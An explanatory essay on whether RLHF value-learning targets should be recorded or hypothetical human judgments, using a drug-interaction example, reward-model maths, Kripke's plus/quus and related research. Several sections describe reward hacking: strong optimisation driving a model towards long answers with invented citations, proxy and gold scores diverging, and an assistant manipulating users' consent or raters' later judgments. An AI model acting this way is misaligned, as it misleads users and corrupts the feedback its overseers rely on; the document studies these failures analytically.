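# Should value-learning targets include hypothetical human responses or only recorded judgments?

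## Recorded, hypothetical and idealised judgments as targets

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to get a system to infer from evidence what people want, because nobody has managed to write it down as a formula. The evidence can be people's behaviour, instructions or judgments, such as a choice of the better of two answers. An early statement of the problem is Nate Soares's technical report "The value learning problem". *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the report, says that a superintelligent machine will act as its program specifies, and that the specification may fit human intentions poorly. Soares already listed open problems with learning values from labelled training data, which is roughly what AI companies now do.

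Developers' main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any output (usually with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise choices into scores). Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that score well, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds another step for cases where several raters judge the same output, in which someone combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. Using a single rater makes that step unnecessary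 but leaves most of the difficulty about targets.

During the last step, the reward model scores huge numbers of outputs that no person has read. These scores can be right or wrong only relative to a target, which might be the judgments people have given, the judgments they would give if asked, or the judgments they would reach with far more knowledge and time.

### A false citation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, a blood thinner. Answer A is two sentences long and says that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and that the user should ask a pharmacist about alternatives. Answer B is four paragraphs long and cites a study that does not exist. A rater with two minutes prefers B because it looks more thorough. Given an hour and access to a library, the same rater would look for the study, fail to find it, and prefer A.

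Chatbots produce answers like B. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three chatbots for a total of 300 references on intensive care for patients with brain injury or disease. Of these, 85 matched no publication. The share ranged from 8% for DeepSeek-V3 to 50% for Grok-4, although the prompt told the models not to fabricate. Web search was off, so a chatbot that can look things up should do better.

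Readers also lean towards such answers. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,600 votes from people who put their own questions to two search-equipped chatbots and picked the better reply. Longer replies and replies with more citations tended to win more votes. For roughly 800 conversations, they also checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.285 in their statistical model), and irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.273). These are correlations, and the association with length was less than half as strong for simple factual look-ups, which the drug question resembles, as it was overall.

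In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 303 participants typed in questions and read short chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the links came at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though valid ones raised it more. Participants checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and they reported less trust where they checked. Neither study gave the same people an hour to check and then asked again, so the second half of the example is an assumption. It seems a mild one, since it only requires that the rater would rather not rely on a study that does not exist.

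### Target, evidence and estimate

The target is what the learner ought to get right, the evidence is what it learns from, and the estimate is what it ends up with. In the example, the evidence is a stored vote for B, and the estimate is a reward model that scores B above A. That model is correct if the target is the vote itself. But if the target is the choice the rater would make after looking for the study, the same vote is misleading evidence and the same model is wrong, even though the data and training code haven't changed.

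Much writing on RLHF assumes a target beyond raters' recorded judgments. Lambert, for example, describes reward models as proxies for the true objective. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' responses often express no genuine preference, so developers should establish what a response measures before deciding how to combine it with others. This objection applies only if the target is something other than the responses themselves.

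Defining a target is also separate from finding out what it contains. The blog post *What is ambitious value learning?* makes this distinction and allows the definition to assume unlimited computing power and any number of queries to a human, including queries about what that person would do in a simulated world with fake memories. This permissiveness is useful because it stops people from rejecting a target merely for having content that is hard to discover. But a target cannot guide any training if no obtainable evidence bears on it, and the post itself prefers definitions that someone could implement efficiently.

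People have sorted the options before. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, listed six things an AI might align with:

1. a person's instructions
2. the intentions behind those instructions
3. the preferences that the person's behaviour reveals
4. the preferences the person would have if rational and informed
5. the person's objective interest or well-being
6. values, meaning what the AI morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

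Revealed preferences are the closest equivalent to recorded judgments, and Gabriel's objection to them also applies to such records. They give reliable information only about choices people face in real life, so they tell us little about rare cases such as emergencies, which may matter most. Gabriel points out that informed preferences, which are hypothetical, put a corrective filter between the AI and anything observable, and that a fully informed, instrumentally rational person can still want to hurt someone. He preferred principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, which moves the discussion from one person's judgments to a whole society's.

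### The candidate targets

Write $H$ for the person, $x$ for a case (say, a question with two possible answers), and $C$ for the asking conditions: wording, time, information, help. Then

$$J_H(x, C)$$

is the answer $H$ would give about $x$ under conditions $C$. A record is a finite list of judged cases,

$$D = \{(x_1, C_1, j_1), \ldots, (x_n, C_n, j_n)\},$$

where $j_i$ is the judgment $H$ gave about case $x_i$ under conditions $C_i$. Since $H$ really did answer, each $j_i$ equals $J_H(x_i, C_i)$. So a record is a finite sample from the hypothetical function, at whatever points somebody happened to ask.

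The notation needs to include the conditions because answers vary with them. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's book, notes that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing, and Coyne cites a considerable literature on how tiny changes in wording shift responses. A standard reward model, however, takes only a prompt and a response as input, so it leaves out the two minutes, and a hurried vote counts exactly as much as a careful one.

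A closed record contains only judgments made up to some date, while an open record also includes every judgment people will make later. Practice has been moving towards open records. The chapter on preference data in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says a main challenge is that developers need judgments on outputs of the model they are training, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes workflows that retrain the reward model repeatedly. Retraining does not settle what the target is, since a developer may collect new judgments only as better evidence about something else. If the open record is the target, its content depends on which questions people are asked in future and what has happened to them by then. A closed record is an uninfluenceable target, meaning that an AI can learn about its content but cannot change it by its own actions. An open record can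 be influenced, because an AI that talks to the raters can affect their later judgments.

A hypothetical response is what $H$ would judge if asked a question that nobody asked, or under conditions that did not hold. Using it as a target requires specifying the conditions $C$. The most modest choice is a one-step hypothetical, $H$'s first reaction to a single short question with nothing else about $H$ changed. The most ambitious is the idealised response, $J_H(x, C^*)$, where $C^*$ gives $H$ far more knowledge or time, or far better reasoning. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes the general strategy as specifying an AI's values by reference to, for example, what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The best-known version of this strategy is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. Giving $H$ an hour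 in a library falls somewhere between the two extremes, and there is no sharp boundary between ordinary care and idealisation.

The notation hides two difficulties. First, $H$ may not have one definite answer to every question under every condition. Some answers might depend on mood or chance, in which case $J_H$ can at best give probabilities. Second, the conditions may change the person. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* objects that someone with different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so simulated lives would not reveal the values $H$ started with. Philosophers call the general mistake the conditional fallacy, which is to define something by what would happen under a condition that itself changes the thing.

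"Hypothetical" can describe the case or the response, and arguments about targets go wrong when the two slide together.

| | $H$ gave a response | $H$ gave no response |
|---|---|---|
| **The case happened** | A rater votes on two replies that a real user received. | What the rater would have said about a real reply that nobody rated. |
| **The case is imagined** | A rater votes on replies to a made-up patient's question. | What the rater would say about a made-up patient nobody described to them. |

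Everything in the left column becomes a recorded judgment once somebody stores it, so the dispute about hypothetical responses concerns only the right column. When a rater answers a question about an imaginary patient, the answer is real and can go into $D$. A developer who accepts only recorded judgments can therefore still ask raters about emergencies, future technologies or anything else the developer can describe.

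### Verdicts on the two answers

| Candidate target | Verdict on A and B |
|---|---|
| Closed record containing the two-minute vote | B |
| Closed record in which nobody judged this pair | None |
| Open record | B for now; if the rater later checks and votes again, one vote for each |
| Hypothetical response, two minutes | B |
| Hypothetical response, an hour and a library | A |
| Idealised response | A, presumably |

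The rater's judgment changes from B to A because of the added time and access to a library. A developer who pays the rater for an hour per pair gets a record that favours A, and a hypothetical target that specifies hurried conditions favours B, just as the hurried record does. The advantages of a hypothetical target are that it covers pairs nobody judged and lets the developer choose conditions that would cost too much to arrange for every pair. An open record that collects both votes needs a further rule for choosing between them. Counting only the later vote would give A here, but it would give B for a rater who checked carefully in the morning and voted in a hurry at night.

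### What makes a verdict right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate, since someone else could have been first. Testing a value-learning target only against existing cases is not enough, because the cases that matter include ones that do not exist yet and that the system itself may bring about. Extensional adequacy for a target must therefore mean that it gives the right verdict in every case, including cases nobody has judged. A closed record of judgments alone fails this test, unless its defender adds a rule for extending it and counts the rule as part of the target.

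"The right verdict" needs a yardstick of its own, and there are at least three:

- **The person's considered judgment.** The rater was wrong about B by the rater's own lights, since checking would have changed the vote.
- **A fact independent of anyone's judgment.** The study does not exist, whatever any rater thinks after however many hours.
- **Nothing beyond the judgments.** The vote for B is simply the verdict, and there is nothing for it to be wrong about.

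Coyne draws a related distinction between three roles that raters can play. They may extend the designers' judgments to new cases, supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes, or hold authority, in which case their decision gives developers a reason to act without any claim to have found the correct answer. The role affects how to interpret the data. When Miroyan and colleagues had three experts re-judge 100 of their comparisons, the experts agreed with the original users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance. That agreement is poor if the votes are evidence of a fact, but unremarkable if they express what each user wanted. Miroyan and colleagues take the second view. They don't treat the preferred reply as objectively correct, because only the user knows the intent behind the prompt.

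Comparing two answers can require more than one standard. The existence of a cited study is a matter of fact, but it is up to the reader whether four paragraphs are too many, and a vote may be the only basis for judging that. Coyne recommends separating the factual parts of raters' judgments from the parts that are up to them and handling each separately, which seems right for the drug question. This helps less where people disagree about whether a question has a factual answer, as they do about much of morality. Gabriel thinks that dispute matters little in practice, since an AI would have to align with beliefs about value in any case. But it does matter for extensional adequacy, because its resolution determines whether a judgment that everyone would reach on reflection could still be mistaken.

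A target should also be robust, meaning that it stays usable when situations change, when an AI optimises hard for it, and when the AI could influence the people judging. Most of the evidence on robustness concerns estimates of a target rather than the target itself. *Preference learning in shades of gray* reports that a reward model can predict familiar preferences accurately and still fail to produce a well-behaved system, and one reason can be that the judged cases do not cover the cases the trained AI will bring about. Collecting more judgments may fix this without changing the target.

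Other failures come from the target itself. Even if a reward model predicts the two-minute hypothetical perfectly, training favours long replies with impressive citations, true or false, and a better reward model only makes training more effective at producing them. The hour in the library is a more robust target, but it picks A only because an hour is enough to expose this particular falsehood. Three of the fabricated references that Seifi and Seyfi found carried an identifier that led to a real publication, so a rater who only followed the link could have been reassured. An AI trained under strong pressure to please a rater who has an hour could end up producing errors that take a week to find.

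## How a finite record is extended to cases nobody judged

Going through reward-model training step by step shows which of the model's scores rest on a judgment and which do not.

### From votes to scores

Each entry in a record of comparisons consists of a prompt $q$, the answer that won, $a^+$, and the answer that lost, $a^-$. Write $r(q,a)$ for the reward model's score for an answer. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$:

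$$P(a \succ b \mid q) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(q,a) - r(q,b))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training then adjusts the model to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i^+ \succ a_i^- \mid q_i)$$

A two-point lead for the recorded winner adds 0.13 to the sum, while a two-point lead for the loser adds 2.13, so training raises winners' scores relative to losers'.

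The loss depends only on judged pairs. After training, developers run the learned function on answers outside the record and use the number it returns. They usually hold back some recorded comparisons as a test, but those are also judged cases, and they tend to come from the same pool as the training comparisons.

Suppose the record holds three comparisons about medicines. In each, the winner is accurate and 100 words longer than the loser, which is inaccurate. Let $t$ be 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one, and let $\ell$ be length in hundreds of words. Here are two reward functions:

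$$r_{\text{acc}} = 2t \qquad\qquad r_{\text{len}} = 2\ell$$

Both give every recorded winner a lead of exactly two points, so they have the same loss. Suppose that, for the question about ibuprofen and warfarin, the accurate Answer A has 40 words and Answer B, with its invented study, has 240.

| | Lead in accuracy | Lead in length | Lead under $r_{\text{acc}}$ | Lead under $r_{\text{len}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
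| Recorded winner over loser | 1 | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| Answer A over Answer B | 1 | −2 | +2 | −4 |

The accuracy function predicts that a rater prefers A with 88% probability, and the length function predicts B with 98%. Any mixture $wt + (2-w)\ell$ fits the record equally well, and it favours A only if $w$ is above 4/3. A single comparison between a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one would help choose between these functions, but even a million more comparisons of the kind already recorded would not.

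Reply length could realistically mislead a reward model. Miroyan and colleagues found that longer replies tend to win votes, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, notes that a reward model may learn length as a useful predictor of preference.

### Low error and large failure

*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that stronger optimisation takes the trained model further towards answers unlike those that raters labelled. The reward model then has to extrapolate where the record has the fewest judgments, so coverage matters more than it would if the trained model kept producing answers like the judged ones.

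For example, suppose 90% of the judged answers are ordinary and worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, 9% are excellent and worth 0.9, and 1% are long answers with invented citations, worth 0. If the reward model scores the ordinary and excellent answers perfectly but gives those with invented citations a 1, its average error on the judged data is 1%.

Suppose we train a language model that starts out producing the same mix to raise the score, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from its starting point. The optimal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and rescales. A weaker penalty allows harder optimisation.

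| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Share of invented citations | Average score | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 7% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 45% | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| 0.02 | 94% | 0.99 | 0.05 |

Mild optimisation helps because the model mostly moves towards excellent answers. Strong optimisation makes the answers much worse, even as the score keeps rising. The regret, or shortfall from the best achievable worth of 0.9, reaches 0.85. The reward model's average error on the judged data stays the same throughout.

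In general, if the trained model produces no answer more than $K$ times as often as that answer occurs in the judged data, the average error on the model's outputs is at most $K$ times the average error on the data. In the last row of the table, $K$ is about 94, so a 1% error on the data allows an error of up to 94% on the outputs, and the actual error reaches that limit.

Theorists have proved reassuring results, but all of them assume something that limits $K$ or a similar quantity. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of judgments, if the reward is a linear function of known features and the data has "feature coverage". Roughly, feature coverage requires the data to vary in every direction that matters. The three medicine comparisons fail this condition because length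 and accuracy always rise together. The paper warns that people who rely on its guarantees in safety-critical settings could underestimate errors, since real preferences may not be linear. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same rate for another method that learns from a fixed set of preferences, again only with sufficient coverage. For learning from fixed data in general, *A Tutorial* (2025) explains that without sufficient coverage, even strong assumptions about the form of the answer cannot guarantee efficient learning.

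These theorems also assume a target beyond the recorded judgments. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) explicitly assumes that a true reward function exists and is among the functions the learner considers. That function assigns a value to every answer, including those nobody judged. Regret is a comparison of these values, so it is undefined and can't be bounded if a developer's target is only the recorded judgments.

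### Reward models outside their training data

Recent measurements follow the pattern in the table. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) examines training in which the reward comes from rubrics, or checklists of what a good answer should contain. It tracks a proxy score, which training pushes up, and a "gold" score, which stands in for true quality. In a medical test that differed from the training data, both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall while the proxy kept rising to 72%. In a science test, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The gold score is also only a measurement, so strictly these results show that two measurements diverged.

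Two training methods can extend the same labels to new cases very differently, so the labels alone do not determine the extension. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels. One method, which filters those labels by confidence, did extremely well on preferences like its training data but scored −0.39 for transfer to a different dataset about harmlessness. Another method, trained on a large general dataset, raised one measure of transfer to unseen preferences about helpfulness from 0.60 to 4.41.

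Small changes to an input can make a reward model misrank answers. *reWordBench* (2025) transforms the inputs of an existing benchmark and measures how often reward models still rank the better answer first. Accuracy fell substantially, in many cases to below chance. Adversarial changes usually caused the worst drops, but natural ones caused large drops too. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) counts 28 transformations in reWordBench and notes that the natural ones may not perfectly preserve meaning, so some changes in ranking could be legitimate.

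Smith, Hajishirzi and Lambert (2025) built *RewardBench 2* around new human prompts, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor. They also set out to make the benchmark harder, so the new prompts probably explain only part of the drop. Scores on the new benchmark correlate highly with how useful a reward model is in practice. By contrast, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the older benchmark went with worse results after RLHF.

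All such benchmarks use fixed answers. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that this limits what they can detect, since a deployed model writes its own answers and may fail in ways that no answer in the test set represents. Similarly, in robotics, *GIFT* (2026) notes that a reward function learned from demonstrations may assign arbitrary values to states the demonstrations did not include.

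### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a version of this problem about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reviews the debate that followed. Suppose Jones has never added numbers as large as 57, and now answers "68 + 57" with 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" Jones has always meant another function, quus:

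$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If so, the answer that fits what Jones meant is 5. Every sum Jones has done fits both functions. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but it is not contradictory, so some fact ought to rule it out. The sceptic grants Jones a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about Jones's mind and behaviour, so the doubt is about whether such a fact exists, not whether Jones could find it.

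Kripke holds meaning to a standard of extensional adequacy, so whatever makes Jones mean addition by "plus" must determine the correct answer to every sum, including those Jones never did.

One could reply that Jones learned a general instruction as well as a list of sums, but the sceptic then asks what fixes the instruction's meaning, since it too has only a finite history of use. Developers meet the same difficulty when they supplement a record with written principles. Razeghi cites Buyl and colleagues, who found that in much preference data the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer. In those cases, raters choose the label at their own discretion.

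A more promising reply appeals to dispositions. Nobody had asked Jones for 68 + 57, but Jones would have said 125 if asked. Kripke has three objections to this reply.

- **Finitude.** Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before taking them in, so Jones has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only there. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though nobody could get it there. But as Paul Boghossian pointed out, the glass could break there without any change to its nature, while Jones would need something like a brain the size of the universe.
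- **Error.** Smith always forgets to carry, and answers 19 + 19 with 28. If dispositions fix meaning, Smith means some other function and 28 is correct. Jared Warren proposed counting only stable dispositions in normal situations, when the person is clear-headed and not exhausted or drunk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this description would have to guarantee correct answers without mentioning addition, and it is hard to see how it could.
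- **Normativity.** A disposition concerns what Jones will say, whereas meaning concerns what Jones should say.

These objections also affect hypothetical targets, though less than they affect records, because a hypothetical response is a disposition. Jones would say 125 in a case the record doesn't include, and that answer fits plus but not the original quus. Hypothetical responses can therefore settle many new cases that a record leaves open. They can't settle cases too big for the person to take in, such as a program with ten million lines, and they include the person's mistakes. A developer can remove the gap between "would" and "should" by stipulating that the AI should match what the person would say, but then the hurried rater's preference for B is correct. Developers who specify better asking conditions to avoid this have the same problem as Warren, because they need some prior idea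 of which verdicts are right in order to choose the conditions.

Kripke's own answer, on Wittgenstein's behalf, is that nothing inside Jones makes 125 correct, but other people say Jones means plus when Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough. This is useful to them, for instance when they choose a grocer to sell them five apples. Critics reply that following the community's standard is itself following a rule, which the sceptic doubted anyone could do.

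### Kripke's argument applied to language models

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) treat a language model's training data as the equivalent of Jones's past sums, along with any finite test, even one made of unfamiliar questions. They argue that Kripke's communal answer helps people more than models, because a speaker faces continuing correction, while a model under test faces only a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases", which this report calls a closed record.

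One experiment gave models an explicit step-by-step rule for adding two numbers and varied only the number of digits. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with five digits and 39% with 35. Of its 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct execution of the rule. In another test, on word problems, two models scored almost the same when solving the problems directly (91.6% and 90.2%), but scored 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to write a general formula and apply it to new numbers. So models with similar records of success can handle new cases differently. These open models are well behind the current best, and newer ones may do much better on the same tests, but every finite test will still fit more than one rule.

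Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, worry that a model might have learned a version of addition in which 2 + 2 is 4 except on line 1,389 of a proof. They do not have this worry about people, who share a biology and a culture and have long experience of noticing and fixing such deviations in one another. We have no comparable experience with language models to justify trusting them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further and argues that no fact about an isolated system determines the correct continuation, and that only a shared practice can stabilise it.

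Tanswell and Berg accept that a reliable model could make its users almost certain of a result, but they deny that this is mathematical justification. Near-certainty would be enough for value learning if new cases arrived at random, but reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest. A quus-like error that would almost never turn up by chance is therefore likely to turn up in training if it raises the score, as the invented citations did in the table.

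### What makes a prediction wrong

The central argument for including hypothetical responses is that they explain how a reward model's score can be wrong for an answer nobody judged. Developers who accept only recorded judgments still rely on such scores and regard some of them as mistakes, such as a high score for a long answer that cites an invented study. If nobody judged that answer, the score contradicts nothing in the record, only what a careful rater would have said about it.

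The argument shows that a record needs a supplement, but not that the supplement must consist of hypothetical responses. Facts can supply some of what is missing, but they do not determine how much accuracy matters compared with brevity or tone. A defender of recorded judgments also has two replies that avoid hypotheticals.

One way to extend the record is to include the learning rule in the target. The correct score for an unjudged answer is whatever the training procedure produces from the record. This gives a verdict in every case with no extra work. But it makes the reward model right by definition, so the last row of the table, with its 94% invented citations, counts as a success.

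It also makes people's values depend on technical details. Suppose we use gradient descent, starting from zero, to learn one weight for accuracy and one for length from the three medicine comparisons. If length is measured in units of 100 words, the two features get equal weight and B ranks higher. If length is measured in units of 400 words, accuracy gets four times the weight of length and A ranks higher. The record and the algorithm are the same both times, and nobody would say that the rater's values changed with the unit.

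A better version picks the rule on principle, for example by defining the target as the simplest function that fits the record. A real reward model could then be wrong, because it might fail to find that function. David Lewis gave Kripke a similar answer, that adding is a more natural way of going on than quadding, which treats large numbers as a special case. This answer works against quus, but simplicity favours the wrong function for the medicine record, because length is easy to define and accuracy is not. A developer could reject simplicity for that reason, but would then be relying on a judgment about a new case. The developer could record that judgment and add it to $D$, which leads to the other reply.

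On this reply, the record stays open, and a score is wrong if a later judgment overturns it. This resembles Kripke's communal answer and fits developers' practice of retraining on new comparisons. It is the stronger of the two replies because it allows the reward model to be wrong without appealing to hypothetical responses. But people will never judge most outputs. If a harmful answer gets a high score and is never reviewed, the defender must either accept that the score was never wrong or say that somebody would have corrected it, which is a hypothetical response. Labelling a random share of live outputs provides evidence about the rest, but only if a correct score exists for outputs that nobody judges. An AI may also influence the later judgments.

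Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, gives a different argument against closed targets, based on three premises. Data about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, so no single function can rank every outcome. And deploying an AI changes what the concepts in its specification mean. Spizzirri's best example of the third premise is consent. When developers train an assistant to obtain consent, the word means explicit approval. Later the assistant becomes good at building rapport, and users approve things they would otherwise have refused. No judgment in the earlier data distinguishes manipulated from unmanipulated approval, because nobody had needed to.

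Spizzirri argues that the failure occurs at closure, when a specification stops changing in response to the process it governs. Retraining on new preferences only partly avoids this, because the system still optimises for a fixed target between updates. Spizzirri proposes a system whose values, and the concepts used to express them, form and change through continuous interaction with people, but leaves open whether anyone can build one.

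The consent example is a good argument against a closed record but a much weaker one against a hypothetical target. The definition of a hypothetical target can stay fixed and still give answers about new situations. For example, one can ask what the person would say about the assistant's rapport after hearing the distinction explained. Spizzirri could respond that this answer is just another fact about a person, from which no "ought" follows. But the same is true of whatever emerges from continuous interaction, so that premise gives no reason to prefer an open process.

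### Asking about invented cases

A developer can rely less on extrapolation by inventing cases and having people judge them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this called ReQueST. Its data still count as recorded judgments, because people actually judge the hypothetical cases.

The trolley problem, in which a driver can let a train hit several people or divert it towards one, illustrates why a learner may need to ask about cases outside its training record. Suppose the training cases include only situations where one track is empty or where fewer people stand on the current track than on the other. Someone who wants to minimise deaths and someone who objects to actively causing harm agree about all of these. To tell the two apart, the learner must ask about a case with more people on the current track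 and at least one on the other.

ReQueST first explores an environment at random to learn a model of what can happen in it. It then uses that model to generate sequences of events and asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It looks for sequences of four kinds:

- those on which several copies of the reward model disagree most
- those that the reward model scores highest, which exposes undeserved high scores
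- those that it scores lowest, which provides examples of unsafe behaviour
- those least like anything labelled so far.

ReQueST retrains the reward model after each round, and an agent eventually uses that model to plan its actions. In a navigation task, the agent started near the goal during training but near a trap in the test. Older methods collected judgments only about places the agent reached during training, so their reward models never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. In a digit-recognition task, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4, and ReQueST again did much better than collecting judgments about training cases.

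In their experiments, Reddy and colleagues made the problem easier in several ways. They simulated users with programmed reward functions, so every question had a correct answer in advance and no user misunderstood a strange image. For the digit task, the model that generated questions had already seen all ten digits. The navigation task was a sanity check, designed so that unrealistic questions would help. In a car-racing game, where training and test conditions were alike, realistic questions worked best. Using human raters involves a trade-off, because the most informative case may be too odd for them to judge sensibly.

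For language models, *Preference learning in shades of gray* describes a related approach called active reward modelling, which selects the most informative comparisons for people to label. Either method would probably find the gap in the medicine record, since long answers with invented studies would get high scores or make the copies of the reward model disagree. But better coverage does not correct raters' errors. A rater with two minutes might still vote for the long answer, which would add an error to the record.

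### When the AI knows everything a person would do

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI with perfect coverage, one that knows a person's complete policy $\pi$, meaning what the person would do in every possible state. They prove that this policy does not determine what the person wants.

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ measures how much the person values each action in each state. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward function forms a compatible pair with a planner that always produces $\pi$, so the policy rules out no reward function. They combine this with an earlier result by Everitt and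 colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, its regret under some compatible reward function is at least half the worst possible.

The natural remedy is Occam's razor, which would have the AI choose the simplest compatible pair. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. At least three absurd pairs turn out to be about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

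1. The person values nothing, and the planner just produces $\pi$.
2. The person values doing exactly what $\pi$ prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. The person values the opposite, and always takes the action with the lowest.

Each of these needs only a few lines of code beyond a description of $\pi$. Every compatible pair contains enough information to reconstruct $\pi$, so none can be much shorter than these. Worse, reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner in the sensible account of a person leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish what somebody wants from the exact opposite.

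"About as simple" means within a constant that depends on the programming language, and one could design a language specifically to make the sensible pair the shortest. The claim that sensible pairs are considerably more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture. Mindermann and Armstrong support it by pointing to how much detail any account of human biases requires, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

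A complete policy includes everything the person would do if asked, so the theorem applies to hypothetical responses as well as records. The rater who prefers B after two minutes and A after an hour in a library could be someone who wants accuracy but is easily fooled when hurried, or someone who enjoys impressive answers but loses sight of that after an hour of checking. Asking the rater which is true only adds more behaviour to explain.

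The theorem does not apply to a target that consists of the responses themselves, because nobody needs to infer a reward function behind them. But such a target still has to specify which responses count. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, which observation cannot supply. They think people can infer one another's preferences because people share these kinds of assumptions. One such assumption is that the hour in the library, rather than the two minutes, is the condition that reveals what the rater wants.

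## Mistakes and missing opinions in recorded judgments

If the rater's judgment after an hour in the library reflects what they want, then their two-minute vote for Answer B was a mistake. A record can therefore mislead a learner about the cases it contains as well as those it omits. Some recorded judgments come from raters who misunderstood what they were judging, and others come from raters who had no opinion.

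### Ratings with no opinion behind them

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues correlated only weakly. Many of them apparently had no view and answered anyway. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to RLHF and sorts raters' responses into four kinds. Its examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies.

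| Kind of response | Where it comes from | Example, with one rater's scores out of 100 | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer. | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
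| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the reply. | A reply that only repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one. | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these cases among raters who had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44, with an average gap of 35 points. Since they selected for inconsistency, the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also had to infer the kind of response from the content. They argue that a greeting gives nobody a reason for such different scores, whereas a neutral reply about a celebrity can look balanced one day and evasive the next.

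It is hard to say how often raters are inconsistent. The paper's main text reports gaps of 15 points or more in 19.9% of 683 pairs of very similar PRISM items, while a robustness check at the same similarity threshold found them in 54.9% of 43,933 pairs.

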